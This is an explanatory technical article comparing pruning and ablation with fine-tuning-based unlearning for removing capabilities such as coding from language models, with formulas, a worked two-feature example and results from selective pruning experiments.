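# Removing capabilities from neural networks by pruning and ablation, compared with fine-tuning-based unlearning

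## What it means to remove a capability from a trained model

Capability removal means changing a trained neural network so that it can no longer do a task or state a body of knowledge. Researchers usually call this work "machine unlearning". Most of it concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which pick up private details, copyrighted passages and hazardous skills from the enormous collections of text they learn from. A developer can look for the parts of the network responsible for a capability and delete them, or train the network further until it no longer shows the capability.

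A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. It multiplies by numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (the activations) from the previous layer and passes on a new list. A language model first uses a table of embeddings to turn each token, a word or part of a word, into such a list. Attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, then alternate with feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately. The last step gives a probability for every possible next token. A neuron is one hidden unit of a layer. It adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, applies a simple function to the sum and sends the result onward through a second set of weights. Deleting a neuron means setting the weights on both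 sides of it to zero.

Training sets a network's weights. The network predicts the next token, a loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and an algorithm works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss. Fine-tuning continues this process on a model that already works, using a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. Nothing in this process assigns a skill to particular weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that developers can't find and delete a piece of information in a model's weights as cleanly as they can an entry in a database.

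Suppose a developer wants to remove coding ability from a model that must still write English. Both deletion and further training start with two collections of text: a forget set that represents the capability to remove, here source code, and a retain set that represents what to keep, here ordinary prose. A deletion method compares how much each part of the network matters on the two sets. Gradient-based unlearning, the usual form of removal by further training, raises the loss on the forget set or scrambles the model's activations on it, while keeping performance on the retain set steady.

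The forget and retain sets must be chosen carefully so that they don't overlap. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Python functions as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They removed the comments from the code because comments are written in English, and training against them would have targeted the model's English too. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) took their retain set from the Pile, a general text collection that is about a tenth code, so they filtered out text from the code-sharing site GitHub. They also concede that their method can only remove a capability that some dataset captures neatly, and many unwanted capabilities have no such dataset.

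### Records, skills and refusals

The word "unlearning" refers to several goals. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) distinguish removing the influence of data, which matters for privacy and copyright, from removing a capability, which matters more for safety.

Removing the influence of particular data is an older aim than removing a capability. It grew out of privacy law, especially the right to erasure in the European Union's data protection regulation, which raised the question of whether a company that must delete a person's records must also change a model trained on them. The target is a specific set of items in the training data. A skill doesn't correspond to any such set, and taking one programmer's files out of the training data would leave a model that codes about as well as before. Pochinkov and Schoots say their aim is to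 remove ability on a dataset that exemplifies a skill, and that tracing the effect of any single training example is a separate matter.

Conversely, a model can keep a capability it learned from data it no longer reproduces. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, describe a model trained without permission on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. A developer could stop it from reproducing any of those solutions and still leave it better at mathematics than if it had never been trained on them. They call this remaining improvement a derived capability. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a specified set of records and use other names for everything else.

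To remove a capability, someone has to decide where it ends. If a model must lose the ability to help with bombs, they must decide whether to remove only the assembly steps or the relevant chemistry as well. If it must lose the ability to code, they must decide whether that includes writing spreadsheet formulas or describing an algorithm in plain English. The training data do not settle these questions. Partly for this reason, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, rate privacy and legal compliance, where the items to remove are identifiable, as the most viable use of unlearning and expect much more trouble with capabilities.

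Training a model to refuse requests is different from removing a capability. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of declined requests, or on pairs of replies in which the harmless one is marked as better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the effect of such training as relatively shallow compared with that of the original training, and notes that much of the effect is on the first few tokens of a reply. A model that declines to write a sorting function may still be able to write one, and a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around the refusal) can get the model to write it.

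### Completeness

The first standard for judging a removal is completeness, or whether the capability is gone from the weights or only from the outputs. A capability is suppressed if the model no longer displays it under ordinary prompts, and erased if the network no longer contains what it needs to display it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate level, where the internal representation of the unwanted material has weakened but partial recovery remains possible.

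Outputs alone cannot show which of these has happened, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a formal argument for why. It divides a model into a backbone, which builds internal representations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. The amount of information about a sensitive subject visible in the output has an upper bound, which a developer can push close to zero by making the decoder insensitive to the subject. The amount in the internal representations has a lower bound that depends only on the backbone and stays above zero however the decoder is changed. The argument does not establish what changing the backbone itself could achieve, and most deletion methods intervene there.

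In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) test edited models with both open and multiple-choice questions, because a model may fail to produce an answer that it can still pick out from four options. A model that writes no working loops but reliably chooses the correct loop from a list has kept some of its coding ability. They also ask that an erasure be persistent, meaning that it changes the weights rather than relying on a filter at run time, and robust, meaning that it withstands deliberate attempts to recover the capability.

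Google DeepMind's document uses a stricter definition, under which a capability is completely gone when restoring it takes about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. By that measure, an edited model that codes again after a few minutes of fine-tuning had not lost the skill, even if it gave no useful answers beforehand. Relearning tests apply this definition by briefly training an edited model again and measuring how fast the capability returns. The document adds that partial suppression can still be useful when outsiders have no access to the weights.

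### Precision

Completeness alone is easy to achieve, since setting every weight in the network to zero removes coding along with every other capability. The second standard is therefore precision, meaning whether the model kept everything it was meant to keep. Barez and colleagues call this locality, and Suslik and colleagues call it specificity. Losses of capabilities the model was meant to keep are called collateral damage.

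Liu and colleagues frame removal in terms of scope. The model's responses should change for prompts inside the scope and stay the same for prompts outside it, and the hard cases lie near the boundary. A test of precision that uses only distant material will miss the damage there. When Suslik and colleagues erase a subject such as Harry Potter, they test the model on other famous fantasy novels, and also give it a broad exam and check its fluency. For the model that must lose coding, the equivalent neighbours might be mathematical notation, formal logic and step-by-step instructions in English. The model could do badly at all of them while its average score on Wikipedia prose barely changed.

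Removing hazardous knowledge is difficult even when it can be measured. Barez and colleagues stress that much of the knowledge needed to attack a computer network is also needed to defend one. Removing everything an attacker could use would therefore also remove much of what a defender needs. Bogen and colleagues add that side effects are hard to predict, since removing one set of facts can change how a model answers questions about facts that look unrelated.

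### The retrained reference

The usual standard for judging how complete a removal is is a retrained reference, meaning a model trained from scratch without the forget data. According to *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026), the edited model should behave as though it had never been trained on the forget set, which retraining achieves by definition.

Yoon and colleagues give the formal version. Let *D* be the training data and *F* the forget set, so that the retain set *R* is everything in *D* outside *F*. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so training on *R* yields a range of possible models with different probabilities. Unlearning is exact if the edited models follow the same probability distribution as models trained on *R*. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below a tolerance τ. Researchers may measure that distance on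 the weights or on the models' behaviour. One common choice comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of data protection. It requires that for any set of outcomes *S*, and with the two kinds of model in either order,

Pr[edited model in *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in *S*] + δ,

where smaller values of ε and δ mean a closer match.

By this standard, the best score on the forget set is the retrained model's score, which may be above zero. A retrained model may still answer some of the questions because the same information appears elsewhere in the retain set or because it makes a sensible guess. For example, a model trained without any source code files would still have seen a few commands in manuals or news stories. An edited model that scores lower than the retrained model has overshot the target, and one that refuses every question has overshot it by a wide margin.

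For whole skills, the reference is hard to define even in principle, because somebody must decide which texts to leave out. Bogen and colleagues use the character Spiderman to show how arbitrary this choice becomes. Removing the copyrighted images leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, while removing everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue takes out far more than intended.

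The larger obstacle to retraining is the computation it requires. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) cites about 1.7 million GPU-hours for training Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B, which would take more than 190 years on a single GPU. Retraining also requires the complete original dataset and discards all the training already done. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, considers even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. An older scheme, SISA, splits the training data into shards, so that a deletion request requires retraining only the sub-models that saw the record. But it must be in place before training starts, and it would help little with removing coding ability, since code would probably appear in every shard.

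Researchers therefore work with substitutes. Yoon and colleagues accept several, provided that the choice is explicit: a smaller model retrained in full, the last saved copy of the model from before it was trained on the forget data, or a repeat of the fine-tuning stage alone. The TOFU benchmark repeats only the fine-tuning stage, using biographies of invented authors that appear nowhere else in the model's training. Google DeepMind's standard doesn't require identical behaviour, but applying it also requires an estimate of how much training it takes to teach the skill from scratch.

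### The claim and the doubt

Pochinkov and Schoots observe that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fine-tunes a model using people's ratings of its replies, can suppress a behaviour without eradicating the knowledge behind it, as jailbreaks show. Their own method, selective pruning, removes the neurons that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. They hypothesise that such methods are "more likely to eradicate the undesired behaviour from the model" than to hide it. They also see a safety advantage in pruning, because it can only remove skills, whereas a developer can usually run a fine-tuning method in the opposite direction to strengthen them.

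Sondej and colleagues suggest a mechanism that would explain the difference. Training changes a weight only to the extent that the weight affects the loss. If the first rounds of unlearning deactivate the unwanted machinery, it stops affecting the loss, and further training leaves it mostly intact. Deletion would avoid this problem because it sets weights to zero directly and needs no continuing signal from the loss. That is an inference, however, and Sondej and colleagues draw a different lesson from the mechanism. They still unlearn by training, but use a copy of the model in which the inactive parts have been reactivated, so that the algorithm can detect what remains.

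Pochinkov and Schoots present their claim as a hypothesis. They suggest that the amount of retraining needed to restore a lost skill could show how fundamentally the model has lost it. They did not measure this, which they thought would take too many resources for language models at the time.

The claim depends on finding the right parts of the network. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey, states that the located component must cover the target across all the ways of asking for it and exclude neighbouring content that should stay. There are reasons to doubt that a trained network contains such a component. For example, a neuron that helps to close brackets in Python may also help to close them in English prose. Deleting it would then damage both abilities, while keeping it would leave some of the coding ability in place. Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge that how selective their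 method is depends on how separable a model's capabilities are.

A model may also duplicate a capability. When a researcher prunes one part, a "backup" part often takes over its task, so Pochinkov and Schoots prune in small steps and recalculate the importance of every neuron after each one. Most methods edit the feed-forward layers, but Suslik and colleagues argue that a good deal of knowledge is in the token embeddings, which those edits don't change. *SoK* (2025), another survey, holds that true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which is hard to reconcile with removing a capability by cutting out a few.

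A capability might return even after a deletion that removed every part of the network responsible for it. Barez and colleagues warn that a model can reconstruct a capability by combining harmless knowledge it retained, and Sondej and colleagues note that a network can come to represent a deleted concept again in neurons that represent similar concepts. Some capabilities can return without retraining. Bogen and colleagues discuss cases in which the prompt supplies the missing information, and a model that reads English well could presumably follow a Python tutorial in the prompt. A reference model retrained without the skill could also follow the tutorial, and could learn to code if someone trained it to. The return of a skill therefore counts against a deletion only when the edited model regains it more easily than a model that never had it would learn it.

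## How deletion and fine-tuning change the weights

Developers choose the weight changes directly when they delete part of a network, but when they fine-tune it, they choose a loss function and the changes result from training.

### Formulas for deletion

A feed-forward layer takes a list of activations x and returns

W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out.

Here W_in and W_out are matrices (tables of weights), b_in and b_out are lists of constants, and σ is the function each neuron applies to its summed input. Row i of W_in holds the incoming weights of neuron i, and column i of W_out holds its outgoing weights. Pochinkov and Schoots delete neuron i by setting that row, that column and entry i of b_in to zero. They choose which neurons to delete using only the neurons' activations on samples of forget and retain text.

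Zeroing both a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights also affects later training. The gradient for the outgoing weights is proportional to the neuron's activation, and the gradient for the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weights. The usual choices of σ satisfy σ(0) = 0, so both gradients are zero and ordinary fine-tuning can't restore the neuron, although other neurons may learn the same function.

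A developer can also delete single weights. If M is a table of ones and zeros with the same shape as W, the edited matrix is W′ = M ⊙ W, where ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. This allows finer edits but requires an importance score for every weight. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses models in which each feed-forward neuron has 1,024 incoming and 1,024 outgoing weights, so this method would need 2,048 scores per neuron. Later fine-tuning will make a deleted weight nonzero again unless the person doing the training holds it at zero. This is because the weight's gradient is its input activation multiplied by the error signal at its output, and setting the weight to zero doesn't make either of those zero.

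Another option is to subtract a rank-one matrix from the weight matrix W, giving W′ = W − u vᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. Multiplying activations x by u vᵀ gives u scaled by the dot product v·x, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The subtracted matrix therefore responds only to the part of x that lies along v, and its output always lies along u. This edit typically changes many weights a little and needn't set any of them to zero.

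The developer must get u and v from somewhere, and parameter decomposition is one source. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents U_c V_cᵀ. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) give each subcomponent a mask m_c between 0 and 1:

W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ + m_Δ (W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ).

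The last term is the part of W that the subcomponents don't account for. When every mask is 1, the formula equals W. Ablating a subcomponent means setting its mask to 0.

Fine-tuning can also produce the matrix. *SCALPEL* (2026) describes a method that trains LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank matrices added to the weight matrices, until the model is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on the target task. Another term in the training loss preserves the model's general language modelling. The result is a low-rank edit like the one above, so deletion and training are not sharply distinct.

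### Formulas for fine-tuning

Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step on the forget set, so that the model gets worse at predicting that text. Developers usually add a retain term and minimise

L(θ; retain) − λ L(θ; forget),

where θ stands for all the weights, L is the average next-token loss and λ sets the strength of the forgetting. Wybitul and colleagues use a weighted version, which multiplies the loss on each forget token by a power of the probability the model gives that token. The ascent then concentrates on what the model predicts most confidently. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) counts gradient ascent among the most widely adopted unlearning methods. The retain terms in that paper compare the edited model's output probabilities with the original's, for example by KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities have moved.

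Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it, and this grows without limit as p approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that once a simple linear classifier has stopped predicting the unwanted label, the gradient is roughly the input x and doesn't shrink, so every further step moves the weights about as far as the last. When they ran gradient ascent alone on a language model, its general performance quickly fell to zero and it began to write gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

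Negative preference optimisation replaces the forget term used in gradient ascent with (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where r is the edited model's probability for the unwanted answer divided by the original model's, and β is a positive constant. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets. With β = 1, it is about 0.18 when the answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value.

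Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on the activations inside the network. The developer chooses a layer and draws a random direction d, which stays fixed throughout training. If h(x) stands for the edited model's activations at that layer and h₀(x) for the original model's, RMU minimises

‖h(forget text) − c d‖² + α ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²,

averaged over the tokens, where ‖·‖² is squared distance. The first term pushes the activations on forget text towards the vector c d, whose length depends on the constant c. The second anchors the activations on retain text to their old values, with a strength set by α. According to Wybitul and colleagues, the updates change only the feed-forward weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it. Every later layer therefore keeps its original weights, including any that it used for the forgotten capability. *Feature-Selective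 Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes a variant that replaces the random direction with a shift along the dimensions most relevant to the forget text.

In all of these methods, the forget term may damage retained abilities, which the retain term then has to repair. Sondej and colleagues instead try to prevent the damage with a technique they call Disruption Masking. For each weight, they keep the unlearning update only if its gradient has the same sign as the gradient of the retain loss. This blocks updates that would make the model worse on retain text, as far as the gradient can predict.

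### Data and compute

| Edit | Data | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing neurons | Samples of forget and retain text | Running the model and recording activations |
| Zeroing single weights | Usually the same | A score for every weight, which may require gradients or second derivatives |
| Subtracting a rank-one component | Target text and a broad sample of other text | A training run to find the component; the subtraction itself costs almost nothing |
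| Gradient ascent with a retain term | A batch of forget text and a batch of retain text per step | Running the model and computing gradients on both batches |
| RMU | The same | The same, but only up to the chosen layer, plus the original model's activations on retain text |

Neuron deletion takes the least compute of these methods because it requires no gradients. Vigouroux and Sharkey use the usual estimate that computing gradients takes about twice as much compute as running the model. Pochinkov and Schoots ran all their experiments, on models of up to about 7 billion parameters, on a single consumer graphics card. They contrast this with weight pruning based on second derivatives, which even in an improved version takes time proportional to the number of rows in a matrix times the cube of the number of columns. Doubling both dimensions quadruples the number of weights but multiplies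 the time by sixteen.

Pochinkov and Schoots cite an estimate that fine-tuning and gradient-ascent methods cost 2% to 9% as much as retraining, which would be a large sum for a large language model. But the share depends on how long the run is, and RMU typically needs only a few hundred updates. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) still says RMU requires a lot of computation, because it computes gradients while going through both datasets.

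Deletion can also take more compute than fine-tuning. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained their decomposition for 30,000 steps to find the subcomponents behind two three-word prompts in a transformer with 28 million parameters (not counting embeddings). They estimate that fully decomposing the largest current models would require several orders of magnitude more scale than anyone has attempted.

### A worked example

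In a hidden layer with two units, the activations are a pair of numbers. A feature is a direction in the space of these pairs that stands for something, such as "this text is Python". Suppose one feature is f₁ = (1, 0), which uses only unit 1, and another is f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which uses both units. Their dot product is 0.6, so they overlap.

The next layer is the matrix W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ, with v₁ = (1, −0.75) and v₂ = (0, 1.25), where u₁ and u₂ can be any two independent directions. The layer turns f₁ into u₁, because v₁·f₁ = 1 and v₂·f₁ = 0. It turns f₂ into u₂, because v₁·f₂ = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and v₂·f₂ = 1. The developer wants the network to forget f₁, so the output for f₁ should become zero and the output for f₂ should remain u₂.

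**Zeroing hidden unit 1.** Multiplied out, W has columns u₁ and 1.25u₂ − 0.75u₁. Deleting unit 1 sets the first column to zero, so the output for f₁ is now zero, as intended. But the deletion also damages the output for f₂, because f₂ used unit 1 too. That output is now 0.8 times the second column, which is u₂ − 0.6u₁.

For a single input x, the gradient of any loss with respect to W has the form g xᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. If the loss is half the squared length of the output for f₁, then g = u₁, and one plain gradient step of size 1 changes W to W − u₁f₁ᵀ. The output for f₁ is again zero, and the output for f₂ is again u₂ − 0.6u₁. Because f₁ = (1, 0), the step clears the first column of W and so produces the same matrix as the deletion.

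Subtracting the component u₁v₁ᵀ from W leaves u₂v₂ᵀ. This matrix maps f₁ to zero and f₂ to u₂, which is what the developer wanted.

**A gradient edit with a retain condition.** The change Δ must now satisfy Δf₁ = −u₁, which removes f₁, and Δf₂ = 0, which leaves f₂ alone. Because f₁ and f₂ are independent, they span the whole plane, so the only solution is Δ = −u₁v₁ᵀ. Training that meets both conditions therefore makes the same change as subtracting the component.

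If the loss also includes half the squared error on f₂ and the step size stays at 1, fine-tuning gradually removes the output for f₁ while preserving the output for f₂. The first step is the same as it was without the added term, because f₂ has no error yet. The second step fully corrects f₂ but restores 36% of the original output for f₁. Each further pair of steps leaves f₂ exact and multiplies the remaining output for f₁ by 0.36, so less than 1% is left after ten steps.

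Whether zeroing individual weights works depends on how the outputs line up with the units of the next layer. If u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1), the rows of W are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and deleting both weights in the first row gives the exact answer. If u₁ = (1, 1) and u₂ = (1, −1), the rows are (1, 0.5) and (1, −2), while the exact answer has rows (0, 1.25) and (0, −1.25). Deletion can't produce these rows because it can only set the 0.5 to zero, not change it to 1.25.

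### Where the precision comes from

The edits that removed f₁ by changing only the u₁ part of the output all have the form W − u₁(1, a)ᵀ, which removes f₁ for any number a. The output for f₂ becomes u₂ − (0.6 + 0.8a)u₁, which equals u₂ only when a = −0.75. Zeroing the unit and the bare gradient step both have a = 0, so they change the output for f₂. The value −0.75 depends only on f₂, so it can't be found from f₁.

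In this linear case, precision comes from knowing what must be kept, whether the developer deletes or trains. Subtracting the component was exact because v₁ already contained that information. It is the direction that reads f₁ but not f₂, which differs from the direction of f₁ itself. Singular value decomposition, the usual way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, wouldn't have found v₁, because it only produces reading directions at right angles to each other, and v₁ and v₂ are not at right angles.

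Vigouroux and Sharkey encountered the same problem in a 12-block language model. They searched for the subcomponents that complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". The subcomponents they found using only those two prompts reproduced the right completions, but ablating them had heavy side effects on other text. The subcomponents could take any value in directions that the two prompts never activate, much as a could above. Adding general text to the search let them erase both completions while leaving the model's behaviour on other text almost unchanged. They note that short memorised sequences are an easy target.

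The difficulty disappears if the features don't overlap. Had f₂ been (0, 1), the reading direction v₁ would have equalled f₁, and the bare gradient step would have been exact. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result for training bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input together. If the layer's operation splits into parts along perpendicular directions, and training starts from small weights, the strength of each part changes independently of the others. A developer could then train one part down to zero without disturbing the rest. But the directions in a trained language model aren't necessarily perpendicular.

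### More features than dimensions

Suppose the same two-dimensional space has a third feature, f₃ = (0, 1). It equals 1.25f₂ − 0.75f₁, so a linear layer maps it to 1.25u₂ − 0.75u₁. If the developer wants to keep the layer's outputs for both f₂ and f₃, the change Δ must satisfy Δf₂ = 0 and Δf₃ = 0. Because f₂ and f₃ span the plane, Δ must be zero, and the layer still maps f₁ to u₁.

Any linear edit that removes f₁ therefore damages f₂, f₃ or both, although a better algorithm can choose how the damage is divided. An edit of the form W − u₁(1, a)ᵀ causes an error of size |0.6 + 0.8a| on f₂ and |a| on f₃. The component subtraction, with a = −0.75, leaves f₂ unchanged but causes an error of 0.75 on f₃. The bare gradient step, with a = 0, leaves f₃ unchanged but causes an error of 0.6 on f₂. Minimising the sum of the squared errors gives a ≈ −0.29, with an error of about 0.37 on f₂ and 0.29 on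 f₃.

Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small networks had to compress features into a narrow layer and then recover them. When the features were common, the networks gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the others. As the features became rarer, the networks came to pack five of them into two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the drawback of superposition with an interference matrix, whose entries are the dot products between features. For the three features here, the off-diagonal entries are 0.6, 0 and 0.8. Bushnaq and colleagues allow for superposition by letting a decomposition contain more subcomponents than the weight matrix has rows or columns.

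Networks can work with overlapping features because they aren't purely linear. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that reading one feature also picks up any active features that overlap with it, and that a nonlinear function can suppress this interference when it is small and rare, although this also shrinks the true signal.

The same three features show how this can help a deletion. Three neurons can replace the linear layer, computing ReLU(f₁·x − 0.6), ReLU(f₂·x − 0.8) and ReLU(f₃·x − 0.8), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When one feature is active at a time, each neuron responds only to its own feature, with strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Larger outgoing weights can restore the full outputs, and f₃ can now have its own output. Deleting the first neuron removes f₁ and leaves f₂ and f₃ unchanged, which no edit to the linear layer could do.

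That success depends on the features appearing separately. If f₁ and f₃ are active together, the activations are (1, 1), and the f₂ neuron responds with a strength of 0.6, three times its normal level, although f₂ is absent. The same neuron does not respond when f₃ is active alone. Therefore, even after the developer deletes the f₁ neuron, f₁ still changes the layer's output whenever f₃ is also active.

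## Pruning the neurons that serve one skill

Selective pruning (Pochinkov and Schoots) deletes neurons without any training, so its results depend almost entirely on whether the model has neurons that serve one skill and little else.

### Scoring the neurons

On most inputs, most neurons in a feed-forward layer have activations at or near zero. Pochinkov and Schoots treat zero as a neuron's default, the value at which it passes on no information, and measure a neuron's importance to a dataset by how its activations depart from that default. They tried four measures, where z is the neuron's activation on a token:

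- Frequency is the share of tokens on which z is above zero.
- Mean absolute activation is the average of |z|.
- Root mean square is the square root of the average of z², which gives more weight to large activations.
- Standard deviation is the spread of z around its own average. A neuron with the same activation on every token gets zero here, however large that activation is, because a constant carries no information about the input.

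The neuron's score is a ratio:

score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The neurons with the highest scores are the first to go.

Suppose the forget set is four tokens of code and the retain set is four tokens of prose. An invented neuron A has activations of 0, 3, 0 and 5 on the code and 0, 0, 0.4 and 0 on the prose. Another, B, has activations of 6, 6, 5 and 7 on the code and 4, 5, 3 and 4 on the prose. Leaving out ε, the scores are:

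| Measure | A, code | A, prose | Score of A | B, code | B, prose | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean absolute activation | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Root mean square | 2.92 | 0.2 | 14.6 | 6.04 | 4.06 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.12 | 0.17 | 12.2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |

All four measures rank A first, but B is three times as active as A on code, and any contribution it makes to coding stays in the model until many more neurons have been pruned. The ratio also ignores scale. A neuron that averages 0.002 on code and 0.0001 on prose would also score 20, provided ε is far smaller than either number, but deleting it would change almost nothing.

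The choice of measure made little difference for the feed-forward neurons of OPT, a family of language models from Meta, but a large difference for those of Galactica, Meta's models for scientific text. Mean absolute activation was the most reliable measure overall, so Pochinkov and Schoots used it for their main results. They decided against scoring each neuron by the KL divergence between its activations on the two datasets, because this takes a lot of computation and shows how much the two distributions differ but not on which dataset the neuron is more active.

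To prune a model, they collected activations over 100,000 next-token predictions, deleted the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, and scored the remaining neurons again in case some had taken over the function of the deleted ones. In OPT-6.7B, 2% is about 10,500 neurons. For research purposes, they repeated this 50 times, until no feed-forward neurons were left. A developer would stop earlier, for instance when accuracy on the retain set had fallen by a fixed amount.

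Rescoring mattered less than one might expect. On OPT-1.3B, deleting the same number of neurons in a single step, without rescoring, did slightly better at first, but the difference was about what chance could produce. The single-step version behaved oddly only late in the process, when accuracy on code rose as more neurons were deleted.

### How much coding ability the pruning removed

In the main experiment, the forget set was GitHub code in many programming languages, and the retain set was the Pile with most of its code filtered out. Accuracy here is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is correct.

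Pruning that reduced OPT-6.7B's code accuracy by about 80% also reduced its accuracy on general text by about 20%. When the loss on general text was 5%, code accuracy fell by about 35%. These are all percentages of the original accuracy. The smaller OPT-1.3B correctly predicts about 70% of code tokens before pruning, so a 35% reduction would leave it at 46% and an 80% reduction at 14%. A developer who could accept only slight harm to the model's general text accuracy would therefore still have a model that predicts code fairly well.

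The edit looks more selective when measured by perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. On OPT-6.7B, perplexity rose 64-fold on code and doubled on general text. The loss itself rose by about 4.2 on code and 0.7 on general text, a ratio of six to one. But perplexity can become very high if the model gives almost no probability to just a few tokens, so a large rise is weaker evidence of a lost skill than a large fall in accuracy.

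The more alike two abilities are, the harder they are to separate with this method. Pochinkov and Schoots found Python harder to separate from other programming languages than code from general text. But they could remove an image classifier's ability to recognize birds with little effect on other categories. Abilities were harder to separate in smaller language models than in larger ones, and harder in EleutherAI's Pythia models than in OPT, Galactica or RoBERTa.

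Next-token accuracy is also an imprecise measure of programming ability, because many tokens in a code file are line breaks, brackets and other common symbols. A measure that skipped the 50 most common tokens, and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's top ten, showed slightly better separation. Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether their pruning removes knowledge of programming principles or only the ability to handle text formatted as code.

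### Feed-forward and attention neurons

Attention layers are made up of parallel units called heads. Each head gathers information from other positions into a list of numbers, which then goes through an output matrix. Pochinkov and Schoots treat the entries of this list as neurons and prune them in the same way. They leave the embeddings alone to avoid blacklisting particular words in every context.

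The table gives the largest gap over the 50 steps between the percentage drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Each figure comes from the best point in a run and doesn't show how much general ability the model had lost by then. Pochinkov and Schoots describe feed-forward pruning as marginally more effective in Pythia, although attention pruning leads by 0.4 points in their figures. Feed-forward pruning leads by 1.3 points on the measure that skips common tokens, so the two methods are about equally effective. Deleting entire attention heads worked much worse, with gaps of 15 to 19 points on that measure.

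Pythia was also the only one of these models trained without dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons (here 10%) at each training step. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make abilities harder to separate, because a network trained with missing neurons may store information redundantly. They saw the opposite, and conjecture that dropout makes neurons more specific to a task and that applying it to attention neurons during training would make those easier to prune selectively too. They cite an earlier experiment by Edoardo Pona in which dropout suppressed superposition, which would fit this explanation.

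The evidence for the conjecture is weak because the models differ in more than their use of dropout. OPT uses a different activation function from the rest, Galactica has no bias terms, RoBERTa fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one, and the models were trained on different texts. Training two copies of the same model, one with dropout and one without, would be a much better test.

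Later work on other kinds of pruning also favours feed-forward layers. *Forget-It-All* (2026), a study of image generators, reports that pruning the second feed-forward matrix gave the most effective forgetting with the least loss of image quality. Pruning attention matrices either badly damaged the images or left the unwanted concepts in place. In *MAAT*, Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues (2026) prune parts of LoRA adapters but exclude the attention layers, because pruning more than a trivial share there destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions.

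### Comparisons with fine-tuning

Pochinkov and Schoots compared pruning with task arithmetic, a fine-tuning method from Ilharco and colleagues (2022), for making GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, write fewer toxic comments. Task arithmetic fine-tunes the model on toxic comments, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original weights. Pochinkov and Schoots quoted the published results for task arithmetic instead of running it themselves. They pruned their own copy of the model until its perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.5, the same increase as with task arithmetic. This meant removing 6.5% of the attention neurons.

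In the quoted results, fine-tuning reduced the share of toxic comments sixfold, from 4.8% to 0.8%, and pruning reduced it nearly twelvefold, from 3.5% to 0.3%. But fine-tuning reduced the average toxicity of all comments by a larger factor, sixfold (0.06 to 0.01) compared with fourfold for pruning (0.08 to 0.02).

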